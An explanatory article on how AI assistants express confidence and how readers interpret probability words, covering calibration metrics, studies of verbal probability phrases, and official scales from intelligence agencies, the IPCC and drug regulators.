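# How AI systems express uncertainty and how people interpret it

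## What does it mean for an AI answer to express confidence?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that developers train on very large collections of text and that answer questions by generating text. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and readers who are unfamiliar with the subject usually cannot tell which from the content alone. The wording can signal how much to trust an answer. "I think" expresses less confidence than "certainly", and "70%" expresses a specific level of confidence. Computer scientists study whether such signals match how often a model is right, and psychologists study how people interpret them.

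An assistant asked "When did the Corinth Canal open?" could give the correct answer, 1893, in at least six ways.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain assertion | The Corinth Canal opened in 1893. |
| Booster | The Corinth Canal definitely opened in 1893. |
| Hedge | I think the Corinth Canal opened in 1893. |
| Verbal probability phrase | The Corinth Canal very likely opened in 1893. |
| Number | 1893. I am 70% sure. |
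| Disclaimer | The Corinth Canal opened in 1893. AI can make mistakes, so check important information. |

Linguists use the term "epistemic marker" for any word or phrase that signals how sure a speaker is. These markers include hedges, which weaken a claim, and boosters, which strengthen it, but some words are hard to classify. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on the tone of AI explanations, classes "might", "possibly" and "seems" as hedges, "definitely" and "obvious" as confident markers, and "likely" as neutral. But "likely" also weakens a claim compared with a flat statement.

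An answer can express doubt without an explicit marker, as in "some time in the 1890s" or "either 1882 or 1893". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) call listing alternatives "implicit uncertainty" in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. Confidence can be implicit too. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a training method that treats added detail, backstory and statements of expertise as markers of confidence. An answer that mentions the canal's length and its engineers sounds better informed, even if the date is wrong.

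Unlike the others, the disclaimer would be the same whatever the answer was, so readers can learn something about the assistant from it but nothing about 1893.

### Four quantities

Suppose an assistant says, without hedging, "The Corinth Canal opened in 1893." Four different percentages are relevant to that sentence. The numbers below are invented.

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct, so it is measured over a group of answers. For example, a model might get 60 of every 100 dates of a certain kind right. Internal confidence is the certainty in an answer that researchers estimate from the model itself. If they ask the model the same question 20 times and 11 of the replies name 1893, they estimate its confidence in that date at 55%. Expressed confidence is the certainty that the answer's wording conveys, which is about 95% for an unqualified statement. Perceived confidence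 is the probability that a reader gives the answer after reading it. A reader who caught the model in a mistake the day before might give that same unqualified statement 80%.

| Pair | Values | What the gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence and accuracy | 55%, 60% | The model's own signal runs slightly low |
| Expressed and internal confidence | 95%, 55% | The wording hides the model's inconsistency |
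| Expressed confidence and accuracy | 95%, 60% | The wording overstates how often such answers are right |
| Perceived and expressed confidence | 80%, 95% | The reader discounts the wording |
| Perceived confidence and accuracy | 80%, 60% | The reader trusts such answers too much |
| Perceived and internal confidence | 80%, 55% | The model's inconsistency does not reach the reader |

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. If all 20 replies had named 1893, the flat assertion would have closely matched the model's internal confidence. Researchers call this match faithful calibration. But the assertion would still have overstated an accuracy of 60%. A hedge that conveys 60% would fix the overstatement but understate the model's internal confidence.

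*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a reader is more confident in an answer than the model is. The model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its multiple-choice answer, which is wrong, while a reader who sees only the model's explanation assigns it 0.95. The paper's experiments also found that real readers were more confident than the model.

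Expressed and perceived confidence are harder to separate than the table suggests, because words convey confidence only to a reader. Yona and colleagues score a claim's decisiveness as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give the claim judging only from the response. This definition excludes what a particular reader brings to the response, such as knowledge of Greek history or a bad experience the day before. The distinction is useful in practice because one gap calls for better wording and the other for giving the reader better information about the assistant.

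### Estimating internal confidence

Researchers can't measure a model's internal confidence directly, but they often estimate it from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that these probabilities tracked accuracy well in large models, as long as the prompt showed the lettered options.

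Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because many sentences can share a meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Entropy, a measure of spread equal to −Σ p ln p, is 0.94 over the three strings, which makes the model look uncertain. Adding the two Paris answers together gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call this second figure semantic entropy, because it measures spread over meanings.

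Another method is to ask the model about its own answer. In the version that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), the model first proposes an answer, then the researcher asks it whether that answer is true or false and records the probability of the token "True". Asking the model for a percentage is different, because the percentage is generated text and so counts as expressed confidence. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the strong position that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it.

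Researchers can also count how many repeated samples agree, as in the canal example. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, drew ten samples per question and counted how many matched the model's top answer. Yona and colleagues drew twenty and counted how many did not contradict it. Counting works even on commercial systems that hide their token probabilities. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that the samples all come from one model with the same knowledge, so their agreement is not independent evidence. A model that learned a wrong date in training may repeat it in all twenty samples.

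These measures are all proxies for a model's internal confidence, and they can disagree. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimators to the same step-by-step reasoning text. For one open model, QwQ-32B, on a set of very hard expert questions, average internal confidence was 0.82 using the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output), 0.61 using token probabilities and 0.70 using resampling. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly. Some of the spread may come from differences in scale, because the token-based score falls between 0 and 1 only after a rescaling that the researchers chose. That is also a reason to be careful with any single figure for a model's internal confidence.

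### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated when its numbers match accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates when correct answers get higher confidence than incorrect ones. For example, three models could answer the same ten questions and get the same six right, but each report confidence differently.

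| Answer | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | no | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| 5 | yes | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| 6 | yes | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| 7 | no | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 8 | yes | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0.12 | 0 | 0.37 |
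| **AUROC** | | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. A perfect score is zero. Model A gave four answers at 90% confidence and got three (75%) right, so the gap in that bin is 0.15. It got two of three right at 70%, a gap of about 0.03, and one of three right at 50%, a gap of about 0.17. Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.17, or 0.12.

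The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties usually count as half. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. In Model A, the correct answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7, which gives 16.5 out of 24, or 0.69. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

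Model B reports 60% confidence for every answer. Because 60% of its answers are correct, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores can't help a reader pick out the four errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this same case as the reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE. Model C ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one but is poorly calibrated, since all four answers it gives 85% confidence are wrong.

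Model C is easier to fix than Model B. Someone who had checked a batch of Model C's answers could learn to read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". Reinterpreting Model B's percentages in this way would not help, because AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) relies on this property when it compares confidence measures.

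ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Ten equal-width bins separate Model C's 85% and 95% confidence levels, but five bins combine them, which lowers its ECE from 0.37 to 0.31 even though the model hasn't changed. For this reason, many papers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better, and Model A scores 0.23, Model B 0.24 and Model C 0.29. Model C scores worst despite its perfect ranking because of its confidence in four wrong answers.

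### Uncertainty about what?

A 70% can also express different kinds of uncertainty. The year the canal opened is a fact, and a person who is unsure of it lacks information that exists. Psychologists and philosophers call this epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin toss is called aleatory, because no amount of reading can settle the result in advance. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) shows that English speakers tend to use different phrases for the two kinds. "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds natural, and so does "there is a 75% chance of at least one head in two coin flips." Both sentences sound odd if the phrases are swapped. Many real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Whether a landslide will close the Corinth Canal next year depends partly on geology that an expert could know and partly on the weather.

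A percentage in an answer can be part of the claim rather than a measure of the model's confidence in it, and anyone measuring confidence can mistake one for the other. The chance of at least one head in two fair coin flips is exactly 75%, so a model that gives this figure could be close to 100% confident in its answer. In "Rain is likely tomorrow," the word "likely" could describe either the chance of rain or the model's confidence that it will rain.

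An AI can also be uncertain about what a question means. The Corinth Canal opened in 1893 and reopened in 1948 after wartime damage, so someone asking when it opened might want either date. Cole and colleagues call this denotational uncertainty. Their example is "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which can't be answered without knowing which game in the series is new. They cite an annotation project that found more than half of the questions in one widely used set of search queries underspecified. In such cases, the AI should ask what the person meant or answer both versions, since lowering its stated confidence wouldn't help. The terminology can be confusing because machine-learning papers such as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) often classify ambiguity in the question as "aleatoric", a word psychologists reserve for chance events.

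### Why a plain assertion carries a signal

When people state something without a hedge, they are normally taken to vouch for it. If a friend says "The Corinth Canal opened in 1893," the lack of a hedge is evidence that the friend knows the date, because someone who was guessing would normally say so. A reader who brings that expectation to an AI assistant will draw the same inference from the same sentence. A hedge on a neighbouring claim strengthens the inference. Yona and colleagues give the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The first claim has no hedge, so it reads as the more certain of the two.

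The inference is sound only if the speaker hedges when in doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, observe that language models often sound very confident even when their accuracy is questionable. An assistant that stated all ten answers in the table without hedging, at an expressed confidence of 95%, would have an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.5. Greater accuracy would improve the ECE but not the AUROC. If 19 of every 20 answers were correct, the ECE would be zero, but the reader still couldn't tell from the wording which answer was wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that such a result can be misleading.

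## What numbers do people attach to words such as "likely"?

When an AI assistant says the Corinth Canal "very likely" opened in 1893, the reader has to work out how likely that is. Psychologists study this by asking people to translate probability words into numbers. The average answers can be very stable over time. "Likely" averaged 72% in a survey from 1967 and 73% in one published in 2026. Individual readers differ from each other far more than these averages do, and the same reader may give a word a different number when the subject changes.

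### A number, a range or a curve

The simplest method is to show people a phrase and ask what probability it expresses. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, did this with 188 people and 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79 and "quite unlikely" 0.11. These add up to 0.90 rather than 1, so the two phrases were not exact mirror images.

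An average hides disagreement, so some researchers report ranges. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles a lookup table from several surveys, including a 1982 study of political forecasters by the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom. According to the table, the middle half of the answers for "likely" in her study ran from 0.55 to 0.85. So about a quarter of the answers were close to a coin toss or lower, and another quarter were 0.85 or higher.

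That range describes differences between people, but a single person may also feel that 60%, 70% and 80% all count as "likely". *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes a 1986 experiment in which Budescu, Wallsten and their colleagues asked each participant for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could express. The typical gap was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

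A range still doesn't show which of the numbers inside it fit the phrase best. To capture these differences, the same team drew a curve called a membership function, which gives every probability a score for how well the phrase describes it. A score of 0 means the phrase does not fit at all, and 1 means it fits perfectly. The researchers showed participants pairs of spinners, which are discs with a coloured sector, and asked which spinner's chance of landing on the colour fitted the phrase better, and by how much. The scores below are an invented example for one person and the word "likely".

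| Probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.9. They don't have to add up to 1, because this is not a probability distribution, and several numbers could all fit the word perfectly. There are two obvious ways to reduce the curve to one number. The peak is 0.7. The average of the probabilities, weighted by membership, is

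W = Σ p μ(p) / Σ μ(p) = 2.07 / 2.9 ≈ 0.71,

where p is a probability and μ(p) its membership score. The spread around W, calculated like a standard deviation with the same weights, is about 0.11. If someone asks this person for a range, the answer depends on how good a fit the person demands. Any fit at all gives 0.5 to 0.9, while a score of at least 0.5 gives 0.6 to 0.8. Budescu and Wallsten think this could explain why people who may give a range, but don't have to, usually give one number: they report only the best fit.

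The curves differ between people in shape as well as position. In one experiment, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak, and 25% were highest at zero and fell steadily as the probability increased. An event with a 1% chance is a nearly perfect example of "unlikely" for someone whose curve falls from zero, but a poor one for someone whose curve peaks at 15%, who would probably find "almost impossible" a better description.

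The curves also predict behaviour to some extent. In an experiment with lotteries, forecasters described the chances in words and other participants placed bids. About half the time, the forecaster's phrase was the best available one for the intended probability, according to the bidder's curves. Budescu and Wallsten call this remarkable, given how many phrases the forecasters used. Still, in about half the cases another phrase would have suited the bidder at least as well.

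### Typical values

The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz that the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran with more than 5,000 participants. He writes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the largest earlier one he could find had just over a hundred people. Participants gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, in random order (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*, 2026). The figures below come from a summary by Thimons (2026) in *Tidy Tuesday*. The standard deviation indicates how far answers typically lie from the mean.

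| Phrase | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Little chance | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 11.3 |
| Could happen | 39.7 | 18.2 |
| May happen | 41.9 | 17.0 |
| About even | 50.0 | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 20.5 |
| Better than even | 58.1 | 6.8 |
| Probable | 71.4 | 12.0 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 10.3 |
| Very good chance | 79.2 | 9.9 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 10.9 |

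People who choose to take a quiz about probability words may not be typical readers. Small differences between means are also not very informative, because people favor round numbers. In an earlier survey, *Perception of Probability Words*, 86% of the answers ended in 0 or 5. The 1.2-point difference between "likely" and "probable" can be ignored, since *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) found that phrases built on the two words were numerically synonymous.

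Two reviews have pooled the older studies. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions and found only modest variation for most of them. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies and found statistically significant differences between studies for 29 of 35 phrases. These findings can both be right, because a difference between averages can be too large to be chance and still be small in practice. The reviews also differ at the bottom of the scale, where "impossible" averages 1% in the first and 7% in the second. A few people who misread the question can raise an average near zero, because other answers can't go low enough to offset theirs.

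The order of the phrases is more consistent than the numbers people attach to them. Kong, Barnett and colleagues (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, asked three groups of medical professionals about 12 expressions. Seven of these had appeared in an earlier study, and they came out in the same order but with different numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite similar results for 23 phrases in British, Greek and Malaysian samples. The order is less reliable for phrases that rank close together and for individuals, since Budescu and Wallsten found that some people rank particular pairs in the opposite order from others.

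Mosteller and Youtz also offer a rule for modifiers. A word such as "very" roughly halves the distance between a phrase and the end of the scale. In Kucharski's quiz, "likely" averaged 72.6%, which is 27.4 points below 100, so the rule predicts 86.3% for a strengthened version. "Highly likely" averaged 85.3%. Negation moves a phrase to the other end of the scale and also halves the distance, so the rule predicts 13.7% for "unlikely". The quiz average was 19%, a worse fit than for "highly likely".

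### "Possible" and the negative phrases

An average is least useful for the word "possible", which Mosteller and Youtz single out as having distinctly different meanings for different people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a comparison of language models with earlier human data, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) describe the answers as having two peaks, one near zero and one near 50%. The human mean they give, about 37%, falls between the peaks. For example, if 30% of readers said 5% and 70% said 50%, the mean would be 36.5%, though no reader had chosen that number.

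Readers can reasonably take "possible" to mean a very low chance or a much higher one. Taken literally, the word rules out only a zero chance, so it fits a 1% chance. But people seldom mention an outcome unless it has a serious chance of happening, and a reader who relies on that habit will assume a higher chance. Adding an adjective does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. "Realistic possibility" has the widest spread in the table above, at 20.5 points. If an assistant says "It is possible that the canal opened in 1893", one reader could therefore think the date is probably wrong, while another thinks it is about as likely to be right as wrong.

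Reagan and colleagues found that negative phrases, except those with "chance", lie further from 50% than their positive counterparts, so a reader cannot find the value of "unlikely" by subtracting the value of "likely" from 100. Petridis and colleagues report that the psychologist Michael Smithson and his co-authors found that the numbers people gave for negative wording were also more scattered, even after allowing for the difference in averages. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, found the same in a larger sample of the general population, and suggested that people find it harder to judge events that do not occur. In Kucharski's data, "unlikely" has a slightly larger standard deviation than "likely", even though it is closer to an end of the scale and so has less room to vary.

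### How the subject changes the number

Most of these surveys show people a phrase on its own. In an assistant's answer, the phrase is attached to a claim, and readers already know something about how often claims of that kind are true (the base rate).

The US National Weather Service gave its forecasters an official meaning for "chance" by allowing them to use the word in rain forecasts only for probabilities from 30% to 50%. In a 1986 experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox asked forecasters what the word meant in reports on other subjects. The forecasters took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken to mean 39% on average, but a "chance" of severe, life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. Sprains are common and such reactions are rare, and this knowledge seems to have affected how the forecasters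 interpreted the word. But the two outcomes also differ in severity, so base rates may not explain the whole 21-point gap.

The effect of severity is hard to isolate because the worst outcomes are often the rarest. Budescu and Wallsten cite a 1979 study by Mapes, who found that physicians gave the same words different numbers when the words described side effects of different drugs. Side effects vary in both severity and frequency, so the study has the same weakness as the flu-shot comparison. A clean test would keep the base rate fixed and change only the severity.

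Readers' own opinions of a claim also affect the number they choose. Belem and colleagues (2024) asked people and language models how confident a speaker was in a statement. According to Petridis and colleagues, models gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the statement, and people showed a smaller effect of the same kind. Using a base rate is not necessarily a mistake, but this is, because the question was about the speaker's confidence, which does not depend on whether the reader agrees.

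Beyth-Marom's forecasters disagreed more about most phrases when they read them in paragraphs from their own organisation's reports than when they read them alone. She suggested that other words in the paragraphs, such as "hostile activities", were also vague, that the forecasters added their own views of the events, and that their feelings about the outcomes affected the numbers they gave. Surveys of isolated phrases may therefore understate how much readers of real answers disagree.

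### Words that recommend

Suppose a doctor thinks an expensive treatment has a 30% chance of helping. "There is a chance it will help" and "It is doubtful that it will help" are both fair descriptions, but the first sounds like advice to try it and the second like advice not to. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality. They found that two phrases can express the same probability but lead people to recommend opposite actions.

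A simple way to find a phrase's direction is to continue the sentence with "because". "There is a chance it will help, because ..." calls for a reason why the treatment might work, while "It is doubtful that it will help, because ..." calls for a reason why it might not. Translating phrases into numbers loses this direction. In Duan and colleagues' table, "possibly" has a value of 0.38 and "uncertain" 0.36, so a researcher who scored answers with that table would treat the two as nearly equivalent.

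Direction also affects the words people choose for a number. The polling company YouGov asked people to describe an event with a 50% chance. Half called it "likely" and 17% called it "unlikely", although neither word fits an even chance better than the other.

Dhami and Mandel add in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that people can use probability words to save face. A manager who is almost sure that a plan will fail might tell a colleague that it will "possibly" fail. A listener who suspects the manager is being polite may attach a higher number to "possibly" than one who takes the word literally.

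### Several phrases at once

Answers often contain more than one epistemic marker, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1893." Duan and colleagues, citing Budescu and Wallsten, say that listeners tend to average the values of the phrases in a statement. In their table, "not sure" has a value of 0.42 and "I think it's" has 0.63, which average to about 0.53. The combined phrase "I think it's ... but I can't be sure" has a value of 0.55, close to that average. One match is weak evidence, especially since these values appear to come from a survey with a seven-point scale, whose ratings Duan and colleagues converted to probabilities.

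Averaging makes sense when both phrases describe the same judgement, but it is a mistake when they come from independent sources. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two sources with separate evidence each conclude that it has a 70% chance. Their combined evidence justifies a probability of 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, but a listener who averaged would stay at 70%.

### Words or numbers?

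People tend to prefer words when expressing uncertainty and numbers when receiving it. Dhami and Mandel report that speakers prefer to express uncertainty in words. Vogel and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Brun and Teigen found that physicians preferred to give probabilities in words, while patients preferred to receive them as numbers. A speaker already knows what she means by "likely", and a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong, but the listener has to guess what she means.

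Vogel and colleagues cite the same study as showing that most people are unaware of how much interpretations vary. However, *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) cites evidence that people allow a wider range of probabilities for someone else's phrases than for their own, which suggests that listeners are at least somewhat aware of the variation.

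The practical argument for numbers is that speakers do not share a vocabulary. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 20 people used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities shown on spinners, too many for a listener to learn. Words are also too coarse to separate nearby probabilities. "Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all averaged between 39% and 42% in Kucharski's quiz, so a speaker cannot use them to distinguish 35% from 45%. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), writing about national security analysis, argue that because probability is a quantity, an analyst always has a coherent basis for putting a number on an estimate, however subjective it is. Numbers also make it easier to measure a speaker's calibration, because no one has to interpret a phrase before comparing the estimate with the outcome.

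Words are a natural way to express uncertainty. When Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about uncertain problems, the participants hardly used numbers. Words can also convey more accurately how little the speaker knows. Budescu and Wallsten give the example of a forecaster who can say only that the chance of a temperature above 75°F is between three in five and four in five. "A 70% chance" would suggest that she knew more than she did, whereas "a good chance" would not. Numbers are also less exact to readers than they look. In another experiment, participants marked the highest and lowest meanings of various expressions on an unnumbered scale. They gave numbers narrower ranges than words, but still did not treat them as single points.

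Numbers can also be vague, which weakens the argument from honesty. The forecaster could say "between 60% and 80%", which shows the listener both where her estimate lies and how rough it is. If she says "a good chance", the listener can't tell how much of the vagueness comes from her doubt and how much from the language.

Speakers can also give both a word and a number. Henrion and Druzdzel built a program that explained its reasoning about why a man was sneezing in sentences such as "Cat is unlikely (p=0.1)". They hoped users would attend to whichever form helped them more and, with experience, learn which probabilities the program's words stood for.

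## Do standard probability vocabularies work?

Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and drug regulators have tried to standardize probability words by assigning each one an official range. These scales make writers decide what they mean, but readers tend to keep the ordinary meanings even when they can look up the official ones. Printing numbers next to the words works much better than publishing a key, but many readers still misjudge the risk.

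### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

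Kent and another board member, Maxwell Foster, drew up a scale. They started with 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but concluded that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. For the second version, they started with the numbers and used only five steps.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 |
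| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

The margins on Kent's scale leave small gaps, so an event with a 15% chance has no phrase. Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and he wanted to ban modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct". He also noticed that terms in the lower half of the scale, such as "improbable", may lead readers to dismiss an important event even though a 30% chance of it deserves attention.

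Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scale gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the precise meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. Supporters had suggested printing the scale inside the back cover of every estimate, but Kent came to think this impractical. Five phrases were too few to write with, and each had already acquired synonyms, such as "we believe" for "probable". A key listing them all would have confused readers and needed constant revision.

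The CIA published a survey by David Wark on the same subject, with responses from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The respondents largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible" or many of the verb forms that analysts used. An official definition was therefore least necessary for "likely" and "probable".

Percentages were an obvious alternative to words, and in January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with printing them in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA. A general requirement to explain uncertainty came much later. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) notes that the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and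 in 2007 the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 made doing so a standard for analysts.

### The current scales

The directive's current scale appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the British equivalent, the probability yardstick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

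| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
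| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on both the US and UK intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap. Its "likely" sets only a minimum of about 66%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The intelligence scales give each word an upper limit as well, so a US analyst who writes "likely" is ruling out a 90% chance. The UK scale has gaps between its ranges, and a 50% chance falls into one of them. The UK limits are approximate, though, and the IPCC describes its own as fuzzy.

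US analysts may use a second set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely", but if they mix the two sets in a report, they must include a note explaining that the terms are equivalent. But in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The author proposes four steps instead of seven, and complains that the present scale demands judgements to within five percentage points. That overstates the problem, since five of the seven ranges are at least ten points wide. A more serious problem, if the author is right, is that analysts write "likely" without thinking of 55–80%, which would mislead readers who consult the key.

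Drug regulators use standard words for how often side effects occur. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information calls a side effect "very common" if it affects at least 1 in 10 people, "common" from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, "rare" from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" below that. The label is "not known" when nobody can estimate the frequency, which is how Kent wanted to use "possible". Patients interpret the words differently. In a study of 120 people taking statins, described in the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, participants who saw "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average.

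| Word | Who is using it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | US intelligence | 55–80% |
| Likely | UK intelligence | 55–75% |
| Likely | IPCC | 66–100% |
| Likely | People in Kucharski's online quiz | 73% on average |
| Common | European drug regulators | 1% to under 10% |
| Common | Patients taking statins | 34% on average |

The official meanings of "likely" include the average meaning people give the word in everyday use, but the official meaning of "common" is far below the patients' estimate. A side effect that 2% of patients get may be common compared with other side effects, but a patient who wants to know whether they will get it is not making that comparison.

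### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

Intelligence agencies and the IPCC rate the evidence behind an estimate separately from the estimate. Suppose engineers want to know whether a slope beside a canal will slide next winter. These four invented cases pair each of two probabilities with both strong and weak evidence.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely (70%)** | The slope slid in 28 of the last 40 winters, and engineers inspect it every year. | A visitor reports fresh cracks in a slope that nobody has inspected, and an engineer guesses 70%. |
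| **Unlikely (30%)** | The slope slid in 12 of the last 40 winters, and engineers inspect it every year. | The records cover two winters without a slide, and an engineer who knows only the type of rock guesses 30%. |

One more winter of data would move the well-documented 70% estimate to 71% or 68%, while an inspection could move the other to 5% or 95%. The canal's manager might therefore pay for repairs in the first case but send an inspector before deciding in the second. A probability alone would hide that difference. The UK government gives a similar reason for its confidence ratings, which indicate how sound the basis of a judgement is and how easily the judgement could change.

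UK analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The IPCC chooses one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues say not to interpret these levels as probabilities. They also tell IPCC writers not to use "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. A fair coin's chance of landing heads is well understood to be 50%, but an expert with no relevant evidence has no good reason to give that number or any other.

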